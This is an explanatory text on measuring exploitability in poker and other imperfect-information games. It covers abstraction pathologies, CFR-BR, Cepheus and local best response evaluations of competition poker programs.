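where x̂ and ŷ range over all strategies for each seat. The list Ay contains the weighted payoffs that the recursion collects at the end points. In the betting example, with the caller as player 1, its entries for calling and folding are b − 0.5 and 0. Once the library has this list, it finds the best response by working backwards through player 1's decisions and keeping the best action at each.

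The sequence form takes up about a thousandth as much space as the full game tree. The matrix A would still be too large to store, so the library calculates its entries on demand. In the board games, it divides this work among processor cores by the first two moves, which have 81 possible combinations.

The poker shortcuts also work in Liar's Dice, where all actions are public and only the dice are hidden, but they are much less useful in Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. A poker player never has more than 1,326 possible private hands, whereas in these two games the moves themselves are hidden, so each one adds to what a player may privately know. This makes even a nine-cell board large. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 3×3 was the largest version of Abrupt Dark Hex for which exact exploitability could be calculated on a reasonable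 budget.

The first player can always win the classical version of 3×3 Dark Hex. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy that guarantees this and tested it against an opponent who moves at random. A random opponent has some chance of playing any legal sequence of moves, so a strategy that wins every game against it must beat every possible opponent.

### A comparison over 7,000 training runs

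Rudolph and colleagues built the library to test the widespread belief that ordinary policy-gradient methods do worse than more elaborate ones in games with hidden information. Policy-gradient methods adjust a network to make successful actions more likely, and they are standard for problems with a single learner. In self-play they can cycle through strategies without settling, as in rock-paper-scissors, so researchers developed more elaborate methods based on algorithms that provably converge. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods would do at least as well with the right settings.

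They compared three of these methods, PPO, PPG and MMD, with four specialised ones:

- NFSP trains best responses to the average of its own past strategies.
- PSRO builds up a pool of best responses, training each new one against an equilibrium mixture of the pool.
- ESCHER approximates CFR with neural networks.
- R-NaD, which produced an expert-level program for the board game Stratego, is a policy-gradient method that penalises the agent for moving away from a reference strategy.

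For each combination of method and game, the researchers first tried 50 settings three times each, which made 5,250 runs of 10 million steps. They then took the five settings with the lowest average exploitability and ran each ten more times from new random starting points, which added 1,750 runs. The repeat runs were necessary because the best result among 50 settings is probably due partly to luck. The whole experiment took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

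PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but were usually worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO occasionally found an equilibrium in classical Dark Hex, but the same settings failed from other starting points. In Abrupt Dark Hex, the median PSRO setting had an exploitability of 1, the worst possible score. Training each best response for longer made PSRO's results worse, perhaps because fewer best responses then fit into the 10 million steps.

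The settings may also explain why earlier studies found ordinary policy-gradient methods so weak. These methods usually include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping actions random. The best average results came with a bonus weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while the default in seven popular software libraries is between 0 and 0.01. Those low defaults suit single-learner problems, which usually have a good deterministic solution, but in a game with hidden information, a player who randomises too little is easy to exploit.

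This is good evidence that earlier studies had underrated PPO and similar methods, but weaker evidence that the specialised approaches are inferior in general. Four of the five games are closely related, and the study tested only one version each of NFSP, PSRO and the CFR-based approach, although dozens of variants exist. Preliminary tests suggested that all the methods would have kept improving beyond 10 million steps. The researchers had also predicted the result and tuned the competing methods themselves, and two of the researchers had helped invent MMD. They gave every method the same number of trials and mostly started from the default settings of published code. But for PPO, PPG and MMD, they started the entropy bonus at 0.05, a value already known to work well for MMD. That probably gave these three methods an advantage, though the trials also included lower values.

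All the learned strategies could be improved, judging by the library's conventional solvers, which store a number for every action. After 512 iterations, a variant called discounted CFR reached an exploitability of about 0.001 or less in all four board games. Solvers like this need the complete rules and enough memory for the whole game. The benchmark games are useful because learned strategies can be compared with a near-optimal solution that the learning methods don't use.

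*NashDreamer*, a later study, used exp-a-spiel to measure how fast an agent learns. The agent learns to simulate a game from experience and then trains partly on simulated play. For Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the researchers tabulated the network's action probabilities at every information set and passed the table to the library. With R-NaD as the learning method, the agent matched the final exploitability of ordinary R-NaD using about a quarter of the real play. The researchers could not calculate exploitability exactly for 13-card Goofspiel or Battleship on a 5×5 board, so the study reports only lower bounds for those games.

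### Programs that search during play

A best-response calculation needs the agent's action probabilities at every information set. Researchers can read these from a table if the strategy is stored, or get them with one quick evaluation per information set if the strategy is a neural network. If the program computes its strategy by search during play, they have to run that search at every information set that could arise, including the many that the program would almost never reach in a match.

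The searches can easily take longer than the best-response calculation. If a program needed one second per search, searching each of the 27.3 million information sets of Abrupt Dark Hex separately would take 316 days on one processor, compared with 47 seconds for the best-response calculation. Some programs solve for all the hands in a public state at once, which reduces the number of searches but makes each one larger. Researchers also have to repeat both the searches and the best-response calculation for each new version of the agent.

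Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, measured the exploitability of LAMIR, a program that learns a simplified model of a game and uses it to search ahead. In every public state, they built the small subgame that LAMIR would consider, solved it with CFR+, and copied the resulting probabilities into a strategy for the whole game. They then calculated that strategy's exploitability. This was feasible in 5-card Goofspiel, where a public state contains at most 30 information sets, and in a small version of the bidding game Oshi-Zumo, where it contains at most 625. With a detailed enough model, LAMIR was less exploitable than an R-NaD agent trained alongside it.

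Searching does not always make an agent harder to exploit. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) measured several search methods in Leduc, 5-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a 2×2 board. Each method started from a blueprint, a strategy prepared in advance, and tried to improve on it at every decision within a limited time. One method, resolving, adds extra choices for the opponent to each subgame. This guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, but only if the search runs until it converges. With the strongest blueprints in Leduc and Goofspiel, resolving seemed to make the agent slightly more exploitable, even with extra time, because the early searches had stopped short of an equilibrium and their errors accumulated in the combined strategy.

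An error like this is hard to detect without an exact calculation, and nobody can do one for the games played by the programs that depend most on search. For Goofspiel with 10, 13 and 15 cards, Kubíček and Lisý could report only LAMIR's win rates against R-NaD, which ranged from 54% to 80%.

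## Exploitability in the simplified game and in the full game

A strategy solved in an abstraction has one exploitability in the abstract game and another in the real game. In the abstract game, the best responder must also follow the abstraction, so it can't tell merged hands apart or use bet sizes that the abstraction lacks. If the abstraction groups a pair of nines with a pair of tens, an abstract opponent has to play them alike, but a real opponent can call with the tens and fold the nines. CFR drives exploitability towards zero in the abstract game but gives no guarantee about the real one. Until the faster best-response calculation of 2011, researchers could measure exploitability in hold'em only within the abstract game.

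### The belief that finer abstractions are safer

Researchers expected finer abstractions, which merge fewer hands and drop fewer bets, to produce strategies that were less exploitable in the full game. Results from the Annual Computer Poker Competition seemed to support this. In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) note that, roughly speaking, the team that solved the largest abstract game had won every year. But winning matches is weak evidence of low exploitability, so Waugh and colleagues tested the belief by measuring exploitability exactly in Leduc hold'em.

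Leduc is played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and one public card follows after the first betting round. The researchers built abstractions of the game by merging some of the private cards, solved each one, and measured how exploitable the first player's strategy was in real Leduc. Once the public card is dealt, every abstraction records only whether it pairs the private card. The figures are in thousandths of a bet per hand and cover only the first player's seat, so they are not comparable with figures in mbb/g.

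| Private cards the abstraction tells apart | Both players use the abstraction | Only the first player uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| King from the other two | 272.2 | 69.0 |
| Jack from the other two | 440.6 | 126.3 |
| None | 755.8 | 219.3 |

When both players were abstracted, distinguishing all three cards gave a more exploitable strategy than merging the jack and queen. Waugh and colleagues call such cases abstraction pathologies. Adding bet sizes could also cause them. In a no-limit version of Leduc, a strategy solved with only all-in bets had an exploitability of 238. Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised it to 373, and then adding bets of half the pot and twice the pot lowered it to 94.

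The last column has no pathologies, and Waugh and colleagues proved that it can't have any. If the opponent is unabstracted, solving the game finds the strategy with the best worst case in the real game among those the first player's abstraction allows. A finer abstraction allows all the strategies the coarser one did and more, so the best one can't get worse. The benefit of training against an unabstracted opponent can be large. A player who ignored its own card until the public card appeared had an exploitability of 219 when trained this way, while a player with full information had one of 491 when trained against an opponent using the finest card abstraction in the table.

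### How an extra option can make a strategy worse

Waugh and colleagues explain the pathologies with a game in which two players choose actions simultaneously. The table shows how much the column player pays the row player.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that the row player picks B. The row player earns an average of 7 against a, 2 + 8p against b, 8 − 3p against c and 6p against d. In the full game, it does best to choose p so that it earns the same against c and d. Solving 8 − 3p = 6p gives p = 8/9, which guarantees it about 5.33.

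Now leave some of the column player's actions out of the game and solve what remains:

| Column player's actions | Solution for p | Guaranteed in the abstract game | Guaranteed in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | anything from 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

When the column player has only a and b, any p from 5/8 upwards is a solution for the row player, including 8/9, which is optimal in the full game. Adding c leaves a single solution, which does worse in the full game than every solution of the coarser abstraction. The row player shifts towards A because c does the most damage against B. But A earns nothing against d, and the abstraction leaves d out, so the row player has no reason to limit the shift.

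Giving the row player an extra option in the simplified game can also make it more exploitable in the full game. Suppose the simplified game has only B for the row player and only c for the column player. The row player earns 5, and it can't do worse than that in the full game. If A is added, the row player learns to always play A, which earns 8 against c, but in the full game an opponent who plays d holds it to 0. The row player learns to rely on A because its opponent in the simplified game can't play d.

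The game with only a and b also shows that one abstraction can have many equilibria, some much safer than others. For one Leduc abstraction, the solver returned a strategy with an exploitability of 346, while the safest equilibrium strategy had an exploitability of 233. But picking the safest equilibrium doesn't remove the pathologies. When both players could tell all three private cards apart, even the safest equilibrium strategy had an exploitability of 358, above the 272 from merging the jack and queen.

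Waugh and colleagues expected pathologies to be common in larger poker games too, because they had not designed Leduc or their abstractions to produce them.

### The competition programs of 2010

With the exact calculation, Johanson and colleagues could measure the exploitability of competition programs, and several teams allowed them to test their 2010 limit hold'em entries. The table compares each program's exploitability with its match result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, with 95% confidence intervals. All figures are in mbb/g.

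| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (instant run-off entry) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll entry) | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper beat GGValuta, PULPO and both versions of Hyperborean by less than 10 mbb/g each. But the exploitability of these five programs ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/g, and Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean.

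PULPO won the 2010 bankroll event, which ranks programs by their total winnings against the field. Its developers did not aim for an equilibrium. They gave it a deterministic strategy, accepting higher exploitability in return for better results against weak opponents, which is sensible in an event scored this way.

All seven programs were much less exploitable than a player who folds every hand and loses 750 mbb/g. Always folding is itself less exploitable than calling or raising at random (2,407 mbb/g) or always raising (3,698 mbb/g). But all seven programs still had serious weaknesses. A strong professional aims to win 50 mbb/g, and a perfect counter-strategy would win more than two and a half times that amount from the least exploitable program and about eight times that from the most exploitable.

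### Larger abstractions, longer training and altered payoffs

Johanson and colleagues also checked whether the pathologies from Leduc occur in limit hold'em. They tried four ways of grouping hands, each at several sizes. Larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies every time, though the gains shrank as the abstractions grew. Two of the comparisons were between an abstraction and a strict refinement of it, the kind of change that had increased exploitability in Leduc. This suggests that pathologies are uncommon among the abstractions people used for limit hold'em. The tests did not cover betting abstractions or other ways of grouping hands, so pathologies may still occur there.

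Longer training, by contrast, could make a strategy more exploitable in the real game. The researchers saved strategies at intervals while CFR solved two abstractions with 57 million information sets each. Exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in the real game it fell quickly and then slowly rose. In a later run with the same abstractions, real exploitability for one reached a low of 277 mbb/g in the first hour and then climbed to 305. For the other, it went from 241 to 289.

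Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. The matrix game suggests that this probably happens because, as CFR gets closer to the abstract equilibrium, it also tunes the strategy more finely to the weaknesses of an opponent that doesn't exist in the real game. Stopping early would help, but knowing when to stop requires measuring exploitability in the real game.

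Polaris beat human professionals in 2008. Its developers wanted some of its strategies to play more aggressively, because poker players believe that aggression does well against weak opponents even though it is a mistake against perfect ones. They altered the payoffs in the abstract game, for example by adding 7% to everything a player won, and solved the altered game with CFR.

The altered strategies were slightly less exploitable in the real game than the unaltered ones, although they should have been more so. A 7% bonus reduced exploitability from 235 to 227 mbb/g, and in a follow-up test with another abstraction, a 4% bonus reduced it from 267 to 261. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the changes may mask some of the errors caused by abstraction. The effect is only 2% to 3%, but it is further evidence that an abstract equilibrium is not the strategy within the abstraction that is least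 exploitable in the real game.

### Training against a best response

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, found a way to compute that safest strategy. Their algorithm, CFR-BR, makes the best response part of the training. It builds on the proof by Waugh and colleagues that refinement is safe against an unabstracted opponent. If only one player uses the abstraction, that player's equilibrium strategy is the least exploitable one the abstraction allows. The difficulty is the opponent, because running ordinary CFR for an unabstracted player in limit hold'em would take 140 terabytes of memory. CFR-BR avoids this in three steps:

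1. **Replace the opponent with a best responder.** In each iteration, the opponent plays a best response to the abstracted player's current strategy, and the abstracted player updates its regrets against that response.
2. **Sample the public cards.** A complete best response takes 76 processor-days, far too long to repeat in every iteration. The algorithm instead deals one set of public cards, calculates the best response only for the part of the game that follows, and then discards it.
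3. **Use CFR for the opponent's early decisions.** Before the sampled cards appear, the best action depends on every set of cards that might come, so one sample isn't enough to find it. In this early part of the game, called the trunk, the opponent stores regrets and updates them as in ordinary CFR.

Step 1 works because CFR needs only that both players' average regret shrinks towards zero. The best responder never has positive regret, since no fixed strategy can earn more over all the iterations than the best choice made separately in each one. The abstracted player's regret shrinks at the usual rate for CFR. With a complete best responder, its average strategy after T iterations is therefore part of an ε-Nash equilibrium with

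ε = Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, |I| is the number of information sets in the abstraction and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. The sampled version has a similar bound that holds with high probability.

The length of the trunk determines how much memory the opponent needs. A trunk that covers only the first betting round is tiny, but each best response then spans three rounds. Running 48 processor cores in parallel then takes 57 gigabytes. If the trunk covers two rounds, the total is about 1 gigabyte, and the strategy converges faster.

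The researchers first tested the method on a two-round version of hold'em that is small enough to solve with an unabstracted CFR opponent. Using a very coarse abstraction of 1,790 information sets, ordinary CFR with both players abstracted reached an exploitability of 144 mbb/g. CFR against an unabstracted opponent reached 81, and so did CFR-BR with far less memory. They then applied CFR-BR to limit hold'em, including the two abstractions in which CFR had overfitted:

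| Abstraction | Information sets | CFR (mbb/g) | CFR-BR (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups of hands per round, with earlier groups remembered | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 groups of hands, with earlier groups forgotten | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Abstraction of the 2011 Hyperborean program | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

In all three cases, more than half of the CFR strategy's exploitability came from how CFR solved the game. The abstraction allowed a much less exploitable strategy. CFR-BR with 57 million information sets was less exploitable than CFR with 5.8 billion. An abstraction with only two groups of hands gave a CFR-BR strategy small enough to fit on a floppy disk. Its exploitability was 218 mbb/g, lower than that of five of the seven 2010 programs.

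However, the CFR-BR strategies lost to the CFR strategies from the same abstractions by between 17 and 26 mbb/g in matches. This is expected because a CFR strategy is close to an equilibrium within its abstraction, so no other strategy in that abstraction can beat it by more than a little. CFR-BR strategies also did worse than CFR strategies against an opponent from an abstraction 100 times larger.

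CFR-BR also gives a fairer test of abstractions. If a CFR strategy is exploitable, the abstraction may be poor or the solver may have found a bad equilibrium. CFR-BR largely rules out the second explanation. Johanson, Bard and colleagues used it to compare three abstractions of equal size that sorted hands by different measures of strength, and exploitability ranged from 87 to 107 mbb/g.

### Cepheus

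A solver cannot find a strategy less exploitable in the full game than the least exploitable one its abstraction allows, so getting exploitability close to zero meant giving up abstraction. Bowling and colleagues did this for limit hold'em in *Science* in January 2015. They merged only hands that differ by a swap of suits, which loses no strategic information. The University of Alberta calls the resulting program Cepheus.

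They used CFR+, which differs from ordinary CFR in two main ways. It updates the whole game in every iteration, whereas most versions of CFR update only a sample. It also resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that has done badly in the past is used again as soon as it proves useful. With ordinary CFR, the action might first have to offset a large negative total regret.

Storing the numbers in the usual format would have taken 262 terabytes. The researchers rounded them to integers, compressed them to 10.9 terabytes and spread them over the disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Each iteration took about an hour, and the full run of 1,579 iterations took 68.5 days and used 900 years of processor time. They measured the exploitability of both the average strategy, which CFR normally returns, and the current strategy. The average was more exploitable, so they discarded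 it.

The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved if someone has found a strategy for each seat that earns at least the game value from the starting position. Cepheus falls slightly short of this, so they argued that the shortfall is too small to notice. Their test is the lifetime of perfect counter-play described earlier. At 95% confidence, the smallest average loss that it could reveal is 1.64 standard errors:

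1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds

or about 1.05 mbb/g, just above the exploitability of Cepheus. The threshold is a convention based on human speed, and a computer could play enough hands to detect the difference much sooner. The money at stake is tiny in either case. With a big blind of $10, a perfect opponent would win about one cent a hand.

The same calculation bounds the game value, which is what the dealer earns under optimal play. Cepheus earns at least 87.7 mbb/g as dealer against any opponent, and as non-dealer it holds any dealer to at most 89.7 mbb/g, so the game value lies between these figures. The difference, about 2 mbb/g, is the strategy's NashConv.

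Cepheus also let researchers test older programs against a nearly optimal opponent. In the 2017 extended version, Bowling and colleagues report matches of two million hands each. They played every deal twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
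| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The figures for the last two programs differ slightly from the 104 and 41 published in 2012. All the programs lost far less to Cepheus than they would have lost to a best response. An ordinary match of 100,000 hands has a margin of error of 31 mbb/g, too wide to distinguish any program in the table from an optimal player.

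The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than its predecessors had, but was much more exploitable. Its developers had solved the abstraction in separate fragments, a technique called strategy grafting. This let them use a much finer abstraction than they could have solved in one piece, but came with no guarantee on exploitability. Johanson and colleagues' 2011 chart, which shows the exploitability of Alberta's programs falling steadily, doesn't include the 2009 version.

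Human visitors to the Cepheus website did worse than these programs. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and ranked them by their results in half of those hands. In the other half, the top fifth still lost 87 mbb/g on average. So a program could do better in matches than most people who tried the game and still lose hundreds of mbb/g to a best response.

### Scoring new abstractions

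Researchers still judge new abstractions by exact exploitability in the original game, but only in games or parts of games that are small enough. Kubíček and Lisý did this for the learned game model in LAMIR. Besides testing the whole program, they solved the learned abstraction alone with CFR+ and measured the resulting strategy's exploitability in the original game. This separates errors in the abstraction from errors in the network that estimates the value of later positions. In the small version of Oshi-Zumo, the abstraction could merge many of the information sets in a public state with little increase in exploitability.

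*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses a large language model, GPT-5.5, to design card abstractions. Given a description of the game, the model proposes features of a hand, such as how easily the next card could turn it into a losing hand, and scores each hand on them. A standard clustering algorithm then groups hands with similar scores. Li and Huang tested the method on two no-limit hold'em endgames with one public card still to come, taken from Libratus, a program that beat top professionals. They solved each abstract endgame with a variant of CFR and calculated the strategy's exploitability in the full endgame. The comparison method groups hands only by their average chance of winning against a random hand. Exploitability is given as a percentage of the pot, and the language model's results are averages over ten runs.

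| Groups of hands | Endgame 1: language model | Endgame 1: chance of winning | Endgame 2: language model | Endgame 2: chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The language model's groups did worse than the simple method's with 20 groups but better with 50 or 100. A stronger conventional method also considers how much a hand's chance of winning varies with the last card. With 50 groups, its exploitability was 0.5% in the first endgame and 2.5% in the second, about half the language model's figures or less. However, the language model needs no program to evaluate hands, which is an advantage in games where nobody has written one. Two weaker language models did worse than the simple method with 50 and 100 groups.

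Because Li and Huang used a form of CFR rather than CFR-BR, their scores partly depend on which abstract equilibrium the solver happened to reach. The endgames also start from fixed ranges, so the scores don't include mistakes a program would make in earlier betting rounds.

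## Local best response, a lower bound from one step of search

Until 2016, developers of no-limit hold'em programs had no equivalent of the exact exploitability measurements that existed for limit. The annual competition showed them only how the entrants did against each other. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response (LBR), a poker opponent that knows the tested agent's strategy but not its cards, and looks one action ahead. LBR's average winnings over the two seats are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, as any legal opponent's would be, because a best response would win at least as much from either seat.

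### Tracking what the agent may hold

At the start of a hand, LBR knows its own two cards, and the agent is equally likely to hold any of the 1,225 pairs that the other 50 cards can form. Whenever the agent acts, LBR updates this range by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the agent would take that action with it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

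new π(h) = π(h) × σ(a | h) / Σ π(h′) × σ(a | h′)

Here π(h) is the probability that the agent holds hand h, σ(a | h) is the probability that it takes action a with that hand, and the sum runs over all hands h′ it could hold.

Suppose the agent can hold only three hands, all equally likely, and it checks:

| Agent's hand | Probability before the check | Agent checks with this hand | Product | Probability after the check |
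|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1/3 | 40% | 0.133 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 40% | 0.133 | 0.25 |
| Weak | 1/3 | 80% | 0.267 | 0.50 |

The weak hand is now twice as likely as either of the others. The update is exact because LBR gets the action probabilities from the agent itself and keeps a separate probability for every hand, with no card abstraction. A human opponent would have to guess these probabilities.

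### Choosing an action

The rest of the method is much cruder. LBR assumes that nobody will bet again after its current action. The agent may fold immediately if LBR bets, but otherwise both players check or call until they show their cards.

Let P be the number of chips in the pot, c the number LBR must add to call, and w its chance of winning against the agent's range. LBR calculates w by dealing out every possible combination of the remaining public cards. With four public cards on the table, that means 44 possible last cards for each hand the agent may hold. With three on the table, it means 990 pairs. Folding counts as 0, since the chips already in the pot are gone either way, and calling is worth

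U(call) = w × P − (1 − w) × c

For a bet or raise of a chips beyond the call, LBR also needs the probability f that the agent folds, which is the sum of π(h) × σ(fold | h) over all hands. It then removes the folded part of the range and calculates a new chance of winning, w′, against what is left:

U(bet a) = f × P + (1 − f) × [w′ × (P + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

If the agent folds, LBR collects the pot. If it doesn't, LBR either wins the pot plus the *a* chips the agent adds to match the bet, or loses the *c* + *a* chips LBR put in. LBR does this calculation for each bet size in a fixed set and takes the action with the highest value. It folds if no value is positive.

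Now suppose that the agent in the three-hand example has checked with 10 chips in the pot, so LBR has nothing to call. LBR considers a bet of 10:

| Agent's hand | Probability | LBR's chance of winning | Agent folds to the bet | Probability if the agent doesn't fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.25 | 10% | 0% | 0.42 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Weak | 0.50 | 70% | 60% | 0.33 |

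Against the whole range, LBR wins half the time, so checking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The bet makes the agent fold 40% of the time. LBR's chance of winning against the remaining hands is only 0.4, because the weak hands fold most often. The bet is therefore worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 4 + 1.2 = 5.2

and LBR bets. Had it kept using the old chance of 0.5 after the bet, it would have valued the bet at 7, far too high.

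If the agent had instead bet 10 into the same pot, there would be 20 chips in the pot and 10 to call. Calling would be worth 20w − 10(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above 1/3. If w were lower, LBR would fold unless some raise had a positive value.

These values are often wrong, because in a real game the agent may raise and both players may bet in later rounds. The bound is still valid because LBR plays complete hands against the agent and is scored on the chips it wins, not on its estimates. A bad estimate leads to a bad choice and a lower score. For the same reason, a longer search or a better estimate of later play would also give a valid bound, but would take more computation. Schmid describes LBR as a small search tree with a poker rule of thumb at its ends, and points out that any method for single-player problems could replace it once the agent's strategy is fixed.

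### What the method needs and what it costs

LBR needs the agent's action probabilities for every hand the agent could hold in the current situation. A record of past play doesn't contain these probabilities, so the agent's developers usually have to help. For two of the programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, the developers supplied the program and wrote the interface that LBR used.

Some programs pick at random between two translations of an unfamiliar bet, so a single query doesn't reveal the exact probabilities, but LBR can estimate them by averaging over many queries. The agent's real action has to come from an independent draw, or the queries would give LBR information about that action that a legal opponent could not have.

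If local best response considers n bet sizes, one hand takes up to 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary hand, or about 74,000 times as much for 56 bet sizes. The factor drops to about n + 1, or 57, if the agent spends most of its computing time solving the end of the game during play, because it then solves for all its possible hands at once.

Each of Lisý and Bowling's results comes from 100,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, they played every deal twice, swapping seats the second time, and averaged the outcome over all the hands the agent could have held, given the betting, instead of using only its actual hand. Together, the two techniques narrowed the confidence intervals by about 20%, as much as playing 50% more hands would have.

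A batch of 1,000 hands took less than half an hour when LBR could only fold or call, and usually up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes. At eight hours per batch, 100,000 hands would take 800 hours, about 33 days, but the batches can run in parallel. The exact best-response calculation for limit hold'em, a vastly smaller game, took 76 processor-days.

### Results for four competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: the University of Alberta's 2013 and 2014 no-limit versions of Hyperborean, and two 2016 entries, Eric Jackson's Slumbot and Unfold Poker's Act1. All four play a strategy computed with a form of CFR on an abstraction of the game, and they translate real bets into abstract ones.

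The researchers gave LBR four different menus:

- **Fold and call:** LBR never bets.
- **Pot and all-in:** LBR can also bet the size of the pot or all its chips.
- **The agent's own bets:** LBR can use only the bet sizes in the agent's abstraction.
- **56 bets:** LBR can go all-in or choose from 55 sizes, which start at a twentieth of the pot and grow in steps of 15% to about 95 times the pot.

In some tests, LBR chose its actions in all four betting rounds. In others, it had to check or call in the first two rounds and could use the menu only in rounds 3 and 4. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals.

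| Menu | Rounds with a choice | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call | 1–4 | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold and call | 3–4 | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | – |
| Pot and all-in | 3–4 | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| The agent's own bets | 3–4 | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
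| 56 bets | 1–4 | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets | 3–4 | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Each setting is a different legal opponent, so the highest figure in each column is the best bound for that program. The lowest of these four bounds is 3,302 mbb/g, for Act1. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 3,180, is more than four times the 750 mbb/g that a player loses by folding every hand, and more than sixty times what a strong professional aims to win. Taking the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the bound slightly, but Act1's highest figure is about 700 above its second highest, far more than chance would explain.

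The results of the 2016 competition did not suggest losses of this size. In matches among the top three programs, the margin was always less than 24 mbb/g. Second-place Slumbot lost to the winner by an average of 12 mbb/g, and third-place Act1 lost to the other two by an average of 17 mbb/g. Although Slumbot beat Act1, LBR's best result against Slumbot was about 700 mbb/g higher than its best against Act1. This doesn't prove that Slumbot is more exploitable, because both results are only lower bounds.

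In the first row, LBR won between 407 and 1,048 mbb/g even though the programs made all the bets and LBR only decided when to call and when to fold. Hyperborean 2013 would have lost less to this passive opponent by folding every hand.

*DeepStack* (2017), which describes a no-limit program that beat professional players, also tests LBR against an agent that folds to every bet. When LBR could bet in the last two rounds, it won exactly 750 mbb/g, which is the agent's full exploitability. When it could only fold or call, it won 250, the average of 500 in one seat and 0 in the other. The agent still gave up its small blind as dealer, worth 500 to LBR, but in the other seat it checked until both players showed their cards, and neither had an advantage.

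### Why LBR wins more when it has to wait

With 56 bets, waiting until the third round to bet raised LBR's winnings about eightfold against both versions of Hyperborean and fivefold against Slumbot. When LBR could use all 56 bets from the start, it won less from either version of Hyperborean than when it couldn't bet at all. Having more options can hurt LBR, though never a true best response, because LBR greedily picks the action that looks best now without accounting for its own future bets.

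An agent that always calls makes this easy to see. The best response to it is to check until all the public cards are out and then go all-in if the chance of winning is above 50%. The chance is that high half the time, and the bet then wins three times out of four. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this earns

0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

LBR won only 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet the pot or go all-in in any round. It went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, and the later cards sometimes made it lose. When it had to wait until the third round, it won 49. If it had to wait until the last round, it would average the full 50.

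For example, suppose that each player has put in one big blind and LBR has a 55% chance of winning. By the last round, that chance will be either 90% or 20%, with equal probability. LBR values going all-in at 0.55 × 201 − 0.45 × 199 = 21 big blinds. It values checking at only 0.55 × 2 = 1.1, because it assumes that nobody will bet later, so it goes all-in. This is a mistake, because checking now and going all-in only if its chance rises to 90% would earn 161 big blinds half the time and almost nothing otherwise, for an average of about 81.

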